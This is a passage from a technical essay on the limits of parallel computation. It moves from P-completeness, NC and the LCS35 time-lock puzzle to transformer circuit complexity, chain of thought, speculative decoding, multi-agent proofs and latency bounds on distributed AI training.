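If every capacity is 0 or 1, a reduction from the 1980s turns maximum flow into bipartite matching, so the June 2026 result puts this version in NC too. The same method works for larger capacities written in unary, where 5 is five strokes, because each pipe can be replaced by that many pipes of capacity 1. It fails for capacities written in ordinary binary, where 101 digits are enough to write 2¹⁰⁰, because no machine could replace one pipe with 2¹⁰⁰ pipes. With binary capacities, maximum flow is P-complete. Readers of Aaronson's post helped clarify the distinction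 between these versions.

Goldschlager, Shaw and Staples proved this in 1982 by translating the circuit value problem into a network of pipes, where a full pipe represents true and an empty one false. In a sketch by Greg McLellan, one of Aaronson's readers, each AND gate becomes a junction with a side pipe straight to the destination. The side pipe can take all of the flow if only one input is full, but if both are full, enough is left over to fill the pipes to the next gates. Karczmarz and Pilarski note that the capacities in this translation grow exponentially with the size of the network, which is why binary notation matters so much.

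Parallel machines can still speed up a P-complete problem a great deal. Karczmarz and Pilarski present an algorithm for a network with n junctions and m pipes that has work of about mn and a span of about m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its parallelism (work/span) is therefore about n, so on a network with 10,000 junctions it could in principle use thousands of processors. If P and NC differ, P-completeness rules out a running time polynomial in log n, but not a speedup of 1,000 times.

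### What P-completeness leaves out

P-completeness concerns the worst case. A fast parallel algorithm may be available if a user's circuits are all narrow, or if the pipes in a network all have small capacities. A small change in the question can also make one available, as these examples show. The last two come from Greenlaw and colleagues.

| Task | P-complete version | Version in NC |
|---|---|---|
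| Send as much as possible through a network | Capacities written in binary | Capacities of 0 or 1, or written in unary |
| Choose people from a list, no two of whom are enemies, until nobody else can join | Find the group chosen by going down the list and taking everyone who fits | Find any such group |
| Pack items into as few bins as possible | Find the packing that results from placing the largest items first, each in the first bin with room | Find a packing close to the minimum number of bins |

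In the second and third rows, the serial part is a particular procedure, and a user who needs only a good answer can sometimes choose another. But Greenlaw and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NC, no NC algorithm can even roughly estimate the size of the group chosen by going down the list.

The definition of NC can also be too permissive, because it allows any polynomial number of processors. That number can be very large, as the new matching algorithm shows. By the end of July 2026, *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC* (Kopparty and Saraf, 2026) had reduced the number of rows in the table from about n⁵ to about 2n³. For 1,000 workers, that is still 2 billion rows and 2 billion columns. A textbook algorithm from 1973 takes on the order of n^2.5 steps, or about 30 million for 1,000 workers, which one ordinary processor can finish in well under a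 second. When asked under Limaye and Husfeldt's post whether the new algorithm would make parallel programs faster in practice, the complexity theorist Eric Allender said he thought not, but he still considered it a major result.

A running time polynomial in log n is not always short either. Greenlaw and colleagues calculate that √n is smaller than (log n)⁴ until n reaches about 13 trillion, so for most real inputs an algorithm outside NC that takes √n steps would be faster than one in NC that takes (log n)⁴. They suggest (log n)² steps and n² processors as a practical limit. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) counts only algorithms with about log n steps as efficiently parallel, because language models now process texts of 64,000 to a million tokens (words or parts of words). At these lengths log n is 16 to 20, but (log n)² is 256 to 400.

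### A calculation designed to be serial

Cryptographers sometimes want a calculation that no number of processors can shorten, because it would let someone keep a message secret for about ten years without trusting anyone to hold the key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed such a time-lock puzzle in 1996. In 1999 Rivest set a public one, which became known as LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Solving it would open a time capsule, and Rivest expected this to take 35 years.

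The puzzle starts with the number 2. At each step, the solver squares the current number, divides by a fixed number N and keeps the remainder. The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* gives a small example with N = 253 and ten steps:

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71

In the real puzzle, N has 616 digits, and the obvious method takes 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the span is also about 80 trillion squarings.

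Rivest could skip most of the squarings because he had made N by multiplying two secret prime numbers. In the small example, 253 is 11 × 23. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The remainders of the powers of 2 after division by 253 repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 steps. Anyone who knows the two primes can therefore replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 220, which is 144. The remainder of 2¹⁴⁴ after division by 253 is also 71. This saves little in the small example, but it cuts the real puzzle's 80 trillion squarings to roughly 2,000. A solver who does not know the primes would have to factor N, which nobody can do for a well-chosen number of this size, although a large enough quantum computer could.

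P-completeness does not support the claim that other solvers need all 80 trillion steps. The puzzle is a case of modular powering, raising one number to the power of another and keeping the remainder, which Greenlaw and colleagues list among the problems that nobody has either placed in NC or proved P-complete. The best evidence for the claim is in *On the Security of Time-Locked Puzzles and Timed Commitments* (Katz, Loss and Xu, 2020), which proves that any way of speeding up the repeated squaring is as hard as factoring N, but only in the algebraic group model. Roughly, this model covers algorithms that obtain new numbers only by multiplying and dividing those they already have. The proof does not cover algorithms that use other properties of the numbers, such as their digits or prime factors.

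Parallel attacks have succeeded against some verifiable delay functions. Such a function is slow to compute even on a parallel machine, but comes with a short proof that lets anyone check the result quickly (Abusalah, Azari and colleagues, *On Verifiable Delay Functions from Time-Lock Puzzles*, 2025). Blockchain developers want these functions to produce random numbers that nobody can predict or influence in time to profit. Three proposals, Sloth++, VeeDo and MinRoot, relied on the assumption that raising a number to a large power in a finite field requires a long series of multiplications. Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues showed in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (2024) that parallel computing can shorten this series. In their attack, the attacker calculates powers of small primes in advance, then can use many processors to search for a way to rewrite the input in terms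 of those primes.

Nobody has published a comparable shortcut for LCS35. The puzzle was still solved about 15 years early, because individual squarings became much faster than Rivest had forecast. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest recalls estimating that a computer in 1999 could do 3,000 squarings a second in Java. At that speed the puzzle would have taken more than 800 years, but Rivest expected solvers to keep moving to faster machines. An industry roadmap implied that chips would become 13 times as fast by 2012, when clock rates would reach about 10 GHz, and Rivest allowed for another factor of five by 2034.

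Clock rates never reached the predicted level. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle in April 2019 on an ordinary Intel Core i7-6700, a 2015 processor that runs at no more than 4 GHz. According to The Register, the calculation took him about three and a half years, or roughly 720,000 squarings a second. That rate is 240 times the 1999 estimate, whereas Rivest's forecast implied a factor of about 16 by 2015.

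Software probably explains part of the difference. Fabrot wrote his program in C with a library tuned for arithmetic on very large numbers, while Rivest's starting estimate was for Java. Processors had also changed in ways that clock rates do not show. A 64-bit processor needs about a quarter as many small multiplications as a 32-bit one to square a large number by the schoolbook method, and newer designs complete more multiplications per clock cycle.

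The small multiplications within one squaring are also largely independent of each other, so hardware can do many of them at once even though the squarings must be done one after another. In a separate attempt, a team led by Simon Peffers used this by programming a squaring circuit, designed for the lowest possible latency, into an FPGA, a chip whose wiring users can configure. It finished in May 2019 after about two months. If it took the 61 days that The Register had reported as the expected duration, it averaged about 15 million squarings a second, or one every 66 nanoseconds. That is 5,000 times as fast as the 1999 estimate and about 21 times as fast as Fabrot's computer.

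Neither solution shortened the chain of 80 trillion squarings. Even a chip that finished each squaring in a nanosecond would need 22 hours, and a second chip would help only if it made each squaring faster.

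## Sequential steps inside AI models

### What one pass through a transformer can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention takes weighted averages of the lists, which moves information between positions, and a small network then transforms each list separately. A chip can work on all the positions in a layer at the same time, but it cannot start a layer until the previous one has finished. The designers fix the number of layers in advance, so a longer input requires more computation but passes through the same number of layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, whether its input is ten tokens long or two thousand.

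Theorists compare transformers with circuits of logic gates to describe what a fixed number of layers can compute. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve. As the input grows, the number of gates in such a circuit may grow polynomially, but its depth, the longest path from input to output, must stay the same. The circuit can use NOT gates, as well as AND, OR and majority gates with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs true if more than half of its inputs are true. Majority gates can be used to count, so TC⁰ circuits can add up a long list of numbers or multiply two long numbers.

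Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass if its internal numbers have at most about log n bits for an input of n tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual argument, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. The hardest operation is averaging n numbers, which majority gates can do in constant depth. The number of layers is constant, so joining the circuits for all the layers still gives constant depth.

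Because TC⁰ lies inside NC, one pass cannot solve a P-complete problem, such as evaluating any given circuit, unless P equals NC. Under a stronger but also common assumption, one pass cannot even determine whether two points in an arbitrary network are connected. Neither limit is certain, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result concerns exact answers to arbitrarily large problems. A transformer with 96 layers may still handle all the cases a user cares about.

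Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any design as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have similar limits, an idea they called the parallelism tradeoff. Developers can train transformers at huge scale because many parts of the calculation can run at the same time, so the tradeoff could be a basic weakness of scaling models this way. Merrill and Sabharwal described the idea as speculative, and added that the restriction might help models learn.

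### How written steps add serial computation

The TC⁰ limit does not apply to a model that can read its own output. When a transformer writes text, it adds each new token to its input and runs again. If it writes down intermediate results, known as a chain of thought, later runs can build on them.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can evaluate any circuit with T gates by writing T steps. In the construction, each token is the value of one gate. Attention fetches the two values the next gate needs, the small network applies AND, OR or NOT, and the model writes the result. The next pass starts at the first layer with this value in its input, so even a shallow model can follow a long chain.

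A few sequential steps add little to what a model can compute. With a million tokens of input, 20 yes-or-no steps have only about a million possible outcomes, and a parallel circuit could try them all at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. The steps also have to carry information. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered immediately.

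Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks believed to be serial. In one, the model had to work out the combined effect of a series of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing, while models that wrote the result of each shuffle could solve the task. Another task was repeated squaring with remainders, a small version of Rivest's time-lock puzzle. With written steps, a single layer was enough to solve it. This version used prime numbers below 1,000, for which a shortcut exists, but it was still hard to learn without written steps. To test whether the steps only provided more training data, the team trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. These models did worse on all the serial tasks.

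### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) extended these results into a claim about progress in AI. They argue that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, models must perform more steps in sequence, not just more computation in parallel. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside the class TC, which equals NC, and they assume that P contains such problems. They acknowledge that their hypothesis resembles Merrill and Sabharwal's parallelism tradeoff. Their additions include specific examples and a theorem about diffusion models.

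The simplest example is Rule 110, which governs a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. Each cell in the next row depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours:

| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first five rows of Rule 110, starting from a single 1, are 00001, 00011, 00111, 01101 and 11111. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation, which makes predicting distant rows P-complete.

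A program can skip some rows, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that one must simulate every row in turn is slightly too strong. A cell ten rows down depends on only 21 cells in the current row, so a table with 2²¹ (about 2 million) entries would let a program jump ten rows at a time. But each extra row in the jump makes the table four times as large, so this shortens the chain of steps only modestly. Some other rules have much better shortcuts. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Its value 1,024 rows later depends on only two cells in the starting row, 1,024 places to its left and right.

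The second example is a group of particles that bounce off walls and each other. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a computer made of billiard balls, in which a ball on a certain path means true and an empty path means false. Two balls that collide leave on paths that neither would have taken alone, so a ball on one of these paths means that both inputs were true, which is what an AND gate computes. Anyone who could quickly predict where the balls end up could quickly evaluate circuits.

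Liu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why AI-generated videos often break the laws of physics. If a model does not track an object that moves out of view, it has to work through every collision since the object was last visible. They also count mathematical questions as inherently serial, because each part of a solution builds on earlier parts. Their example of school arithmetic is weaker evidence, because such questions need only a few steps and P-completeness concerns what happens as problems grow.

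Diffusion models, which most image generators use, start from random noise and remove it over many sequential steps. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network that removes the noise is in TC⁰, the whole model can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with infinitely many steps. They rely on an earlier result that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to d/T, where T is the number of steps and d roughly measures how many independent quantities the answer contains. For an answer of fixed size, a fixed number of steps therefore comes close enough, however long the input is. This fits experiments they cite, in which image quality stopped improving at about 300 steps and a diffusion language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

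The theorem does not apply if d grows with the problem, or if developers train the network poorly or for a different purpose. It therefore leaves open what a diffusion model could do by writing a longer answer for a harder problem.

Liu and colleagues also list limitations of the hypothesis. Like P-completeness, seriality concerns the worst case, and an approximate parallel answer may be good enough. For problems harder than those in P, the main obstacle may be the total amount of computation rather than the number of sequential steps. Where the hypothesis holds, they argue, AI will need more processors and also faster ones, with less delay in moving data.

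### Why models write one token at a time

A model can process a prompt in one parallel pass because all the prompt's tokens already exist. It has to write its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that arithmetic speed mostly limits prompt processing, while memory bandwidth limits answer generation.

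Suppose a model has 30 billion weights of two bytes each and runs on one H100. For every new token, the chip must read all 60 billion bytes from memory, which takes about 18 milliseconds at the 3.35 trillion bytes per second in Nvidia's specifications. The arithmetic, about 60 billion FLOP, would take only 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed. An answer of 10,000 tokens would take about three minutes, and the arithmetic units would be idle for most of that time. Companies use the spare capacity by serving many users at once, since one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. This increases total output but does not speed up any single answer.

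Speculative decoding uses the spare arithmetic to speed up a single answer. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe the procedure:

1. A small, fast draft model writes g tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all the drafted tokens in one parallel pass, as it would a prompt. This gives the probability p that it would have written each token itself. The draft model gave the token probability q.
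3. Going through the draft in order, the program keeps a token if p is at least q. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p/q.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model considers more likely than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference. If it keeps the whole draft, the same pass provides one extra token.

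This procedure does not change the probabilities of the large model's output. Suppose the large model would write "cat" 30% of the time and "dog" 70%, while the draft model writes "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%. The program keeps half of the "cat" drafts, which gives 30%, and all of the "dog" drafts, which gives 40%. It replaces the rejected "cat" drafts with "dog", which raises "dog" to 70%.

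Let a be the acceptance rate, the chance that the program keeps a drafted token if it has kept all those before it. Every pass yields at least one token. It yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on:

expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this is (1 − 0.328)/0.2, or about 3.4 tokens. Longer drafts soon stop helping:

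| Acceptance rate | 2 drafted tokens | 4 drafted tokens | 8 drafted tokens | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 3.36 | 4.33 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 4.10 | 6.13 | 10 |

The speedup is smaller than the yield because the draft model also takes time. If each drafted token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, four add 20%, and the 3.4-fold yield becomes a 2.8-fold speedup. The large model also does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token, because it processes five positions for every 3.4 tokens the program keeps.

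The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of acceptance. In practice the chance varies along the draft, so *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) uses a separate rate for each position and multiplies the rates. A hard token near the start can therefore waste an otherwise good draft.

Leviathan and colleagues measured speedups of two to three times on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports lower acceptance rates, from 52% for mathematics to 57% for chat, when a model with 1 billion weights drafted for one with 7 billion. Those rates would give only about two tokens per pass. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that an acceptance rate of 80% would raise throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B, and double it for the larger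 Llama 3.1 405B, at the same cost per token. Even with these gains, the number of passes still grows in proportion to the length of the answer.

### Longer reasoning or more attempts

Someone with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long chain of thought or for many separate attempts. The attempts can run at the same time, and the program can then choose the most common answer or one that passes a check.

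Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, constructed a task where separate attempts work badly. The model sees a list of links in a network and must decide which of two points is connected to a given starting point. The researchers proved that a polynomial number of constant-length attempts does barely better than guessing, assuming that TC⁰ does not contain all the problems solvable with very little memory. Combining the attempts by majority vote does not help, because the vote is itself a TC⁰ calculation. One chain of polynomial length solves the task.

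Their experiments used networks with a series of junctions, where a wrong turn leads to a dead end or a detour. Small transformers that learned to write out a full search, including wrong turns, solved every test case with five junctions. Those that learned to write only the shortest route almost never found a valid one. They succeeded as often as random choice at each junction would. That rate is 1 in 768 for five junctions and falls by a factor of four with each additional junction, so it would take many hundreds of short attempts to match one long search.

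On ordinary mathematics and science questions, the results depend on how long the model has already been reasoning. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five models, comparing successive attempts, each building on the last, with separate attempts followed by a vote. With the same number of tokens for each method, successive attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six separate ones. A limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt probably widened this gap, because only successive attempts could continue a solution that needed more. *L1* (2025) also found separate attempts almost always worse at equal token counts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), where a model had to carry out many steps without an error, step-by-step reasoning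 helped substantially and voting only marginally.

In other experiments, once the chain was already long, making separate attempts worked better than extending it. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than prompting the model to keep thinking after it had finished. In *ParaThinker* (2025), a single chain stopped improving beyond 32,000 tokens, while a model trained to combine parallel chains continued to improve. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that extra attempts helped more than longer chains once each chain was long enough for the task.

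Long chains may stop improving because models get stuck, rather than because the problem has no serial steps left. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found that 53.8% of runs that repeatedly revised an answer settled within four rounds on a set of answers they rarely left. Switching between two models helped runs escape these sets, and those runs then found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more problems than separate attempts did. Both methods had the same number of attempts, but not necessarily the same number of tokens.

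### Mathematical proofs by many agents

In 2026 OpenAI used parallel agents, copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages, to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture states that if removing any single link from a network would never disconnect two points, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the proof took 64 agents just under an hour.

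The mathematician Thomas Bloom called the proof short and elementary, and thought people could have found it in the 1980s. He suspected that mathematicians had tried the obvious version of the key step, seen it fail and given up, while the AI kept trying small variations. Such variations are easy to divide among agents.

However, the agents did not work entirely separately. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* told them to start with different approaches and share ideas only after developing them. A root agent was to combine and challenge the results, then launch new rounds, each of which could build on the one before. Each agent could also write its own long chain of thought.

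In September 2026 a much larger group of AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They proved that, under the standard equations, a smoothly moving fluid subject to a smooth force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents ran at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 ran throughout, each wrote an average of 13 million tokens, or 41 a second. One agent writing at that speed would need about 100 years to write as much.

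This run also had several stages that depended on each other. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later, OpenAI collected the most useful insights from each group and passed them to others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. The 88 hours do not include those years of human work.

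These proofs are strong evidence that parallel search can produce major results within days, including on problems that people expected to require long reasoning. They are consistent with the TC⁰ limit, which applies to a single pass, because the agents wrote billions of tokens and read them back. They are also consistent with the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. Searching for a proof is in general harder than the problems in P, and Liu and colleagues expected the total amount of computation to matter most for such problems. A proof search can also succeed as soon as one agent has the right idea, whereas a guess at a distant row of Rule 110 is hard to check.

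OpenAI did not report how long one agent, or 1,000, would have taken on the same problem. The 100 years of writing therefore do not measure the speedup, since a single agent might have avoided repeated work and needed far fewer tokens, or might never have found the proof. It is also unclear whether 100,000 agents would have finished much sooner than 10,000.

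## Spreading one AI training run across many chips

Ten thousand agents can work on a proof while exchanging only occasional messages, but the chips that train a model must communicate much more because they all work on the same weights. Training is a long series of updates. In each one, the chips run a batch of text forwards through the model's layers, then work backwards through them to calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. They use the gradient to adjust all the weights, and the next update starts from the new weights.

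A single chip cannot store a large model during training. If each chip keeps its own copy of everything, training takes 18 bytes of memory per weight, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026). Those bytes hold the weight at two levels of precision, its gradient and two running averages that help set the next adjustment. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory, enough for about 4 billion weights.

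### Four ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips has a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then add up their gradients so every copy makes the same adjustment. Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices within each layer across chips, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few of the layers, and each chip passes its results to the one holding the next layers, as on an assembly line.

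Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Different chips store different experts, so the numbers that represent a token must travel to the chosen experts and back.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, worked out how much traffic each method needs. Adding up one number from each of N chips and giving every chip the total requires the chips to receive at least 2(N − 1) numbers in total. Data parallelism does this for every weight, once per update. The table applies their formulas to a model with 100 blocks of layers, 121 billion weights and a batch of 4 million tokens, divided eight ways. The last row is for a mixture-of-experts model of the same width that sends each token to one expert per layer.

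| Method | When the chips communicate | Numbers sent per update |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Once per update | 1.7 trillion |
| Tensor parallelism | Within every layer | 138 trillion |
| Pipeline parallelism | Whenever part of the batch moves to the next chip | 0.7 trillion |
| Expert parallelism | In every layer that has experts | 8.5 trillion |

Tensor parallelism therefore needs the fastest links, usually those between the GPUs in one server. But it can cut a matrix in both directions, so on large systems its traffic grows only with the square root of the number of chips, while data and pipeline traffic grow in direct proportion. Combining the methods produces the least traffic. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the best way to use 16 times as many chips is to have twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline stages and four times as many pieces per layer.

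Tao and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI ran a model with 1.2 trillion weights on 512 of Nvidia's B300 chips. They used eight pipeline stages and spread the experts over groups of eight chips. They left out tensor parallelism because each expert fitted on one chip and the extra traffic would have competed for the same fast links. The chips reached 38% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, although part of the calculation used a faster 8-bit format. The team assigned tokens to experts at random for this test, so the result measures the system's speed and not how well the model learns.

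### Two chains that stay serial

None of these methods removes the two chains of dependent steps in training, from layer to layer and from update to update.

The chain of layers leaves chips idle in a pipeline. If the whole batch moved through eight stages together, only one stage would be working at any time and the chips would be idle for 87.5% of the time. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. With P stages and m microbatches of equal size, the last stage waits for P − 1 turns before its first microbatch arrives, then works for m turns. The backward pass mirrors this, so

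idle fraction = (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

With eight stages, the idle fraction is 47% for 8 microbatches and 11% for 56. Developers can also give each chip several separate groups of layers, so that each microbatch passes through the pipeline several times. With four groups per chip, 8 microbatches keep the chips as busy as 32 otherwise would. This cuts the idle fraction to 18% but requires about four times as many transfers between chips.

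A newer schedule removes the idle time. During the backward pass, a stage calculates the gradients the previous stage needs and the gradients of its own weights. Only the first calculation holds up other chips, so the stage can do the second when it would otherwise be idle. This requires at least 2P − 1 microbatches for P stages, or 15 for eight stages, and roughly twice the memory of the schedule with several groups per chip.

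### Memory bandwidth

Cutting a batch into smaller pieces eventually makes the matrices too small for the chip's memory to keep up. The H100 can perform 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates (one multiplication and one addition each, or 2 FLOP) per second on 8-bit numbers. Its memory bandwidth is 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so to stay fully busy it must perform about 299 multiply-accumulates for every byte it moves. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-accumulates and moves at least 3n² bytes, which gives at most n/3 multiply-accumulates per byte. The matrices therefore need at least about 900 rows and columns to keep the arithmetic units from waiting for data.

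Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures imply that 16-bit arithmetic became about eight times as fast between Nvidia's V100 in 2017 and its H100 in 2022, while memory bandwidth rose less than fourfold. The gap has since stopped widening, at least on Nvidia's chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, the B300 has about 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 2.3 times its 16-bit speed.

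Larger batches help because they produce larger matrices and let the chips spend a smaller share of their time exchanging data. On eight B300 chips, Tao and colleagues raised the batch size from about 131,000 tokens to 4.2 million. With data parallelism, the chips' speed rose from 25% to 41% of peak.

### Limits from bandwidth and latency

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator to estimate how large a training run can become before these overheads dominate, which nobody can test directly because it would take millions of chips. The simulator searches for the fastest way to combine the four methods. They assumed a three-month run and 20 training tokens per weight, a widely used ratio for getting the most from a given amount of computing.

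With H100s in servers of eight, utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) starts to fall substantially for training runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The paper defines this point as where utilisation drops to 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish a run in three months. The paper usually rounds these limits to 10²⁸ and 10³¹. The older A100 had a slightly higher first limit, 3 × 10²⁸, because the H100's arithmetic speed had grown more than its memory and network bandwidth.

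The first limit comes from bandwidth, and developers can still make progress beyond it by buying more hardware. If utilisation is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips, as in one of the cases the paper describes, using eight times as many chips halves utilisation but still gets four times as much work done. The second limit comes from latency. Beyond it, extra chips add nothing, as Amdahl's law predicts for any fixed serial time.

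To calculate the latency limit, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify the model to L = 100 blocks, each with two weight matrices. They assume that each multiplication, including the exchange of its result, takes at least t_L = 9 microseconds. They had measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on an A100, and network delays are also a few microseconds. A batch has b = 4 million tokens.

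1. With one block per stage, the pipeline needs about 200 microbatches to stay busy. Each stage performs six multiplications per microbatch, two forwards and four backwards. An update therefore takes at least 200 × 6 × 9 microseconds, or 10.8 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 730 million updates.
3. At 4 million tokens per update, the model reads 2.9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. With 20 tokens per weight, it has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ weights.
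4. Training takes three multiply-accumulates per weight for each token. The total is 1.3 × 10³⁰ multiply-accumulates, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

In general, if t_train is the length of the run, the total computation T at good utilisation satisfies

T ≤ (1/960) × (b/L × t_train/t_L)² multiply-accumulates

Halving the latency would quadruple this bound. Twice as many updates would fit into three months, so the model could train on twice as many tokens and, at 20 tokens per weight, have twice as many weights. The total computation is proportional to the number of tokens times the number of weights. Doubling the batch size or the length of the run would have the same effect. If the model's size were fixed, each of these changes would only double the computation.

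Developers could go further by leaving most of the chips idle. Each update then takes only 3.6 milliseconds, the time needed for the chain of four multiplications per block, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Three times as many updates fit into the run, which multiplies the bound by nine and gives the limit of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

These delays hardly mattered in 2024, when a typical multiplication during training took 1 to 10 milliseconds. They would matter if developers used far more chips to make each update faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware, including a network that links any number of chips at the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's connection within a server:

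| Hardware | Run size at which utilisation falls |
|---|---|
| H100 servers with a standard network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Both, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Increasing bandwidth or reducing latency alone raises the limit by a factor of 5 to 20, while doing both raises it 2,500-fold. Optical links between chips are one way to provide the extra bandwidth. Technology like today's probably can't cut latency more than tenfold, since that would already bring the delay between chips down to only several times that of a memory access.

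The simulator optimistically assumes that chips never fail and that every expert receives the same number of tokens. But a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so developers might run out of money before they reached the latency limit.

### How large a batch is useful

Batch size is the most uncertain number in these limits. A gradient calculated from one batch is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and a larger batch makes it more precise. When batches are small, doubling their size halves the number of updates a model needs to reach a given quality. Eventually the estimate is so precise that enlarging the batch further barely improves it.

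Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described this in 2018 with a formula that Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found to fit their own training runs well. For a batch of B tokens,

updates needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

tokens needed = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

Here S_min and D_min are the smallest possible numbers of updates and tokens, and B_crit is the critical batch size. Training at this batch size takes twice the minimum of each. Quadrupling the batch size cuts the updates from 2 to 1.25 times the minimum but raises the tokens from 2 to 5 times the minimum. Other researchers define the critical batch size more strictly, as the largest batch that causes little or no loss of quality for the same amount of data.

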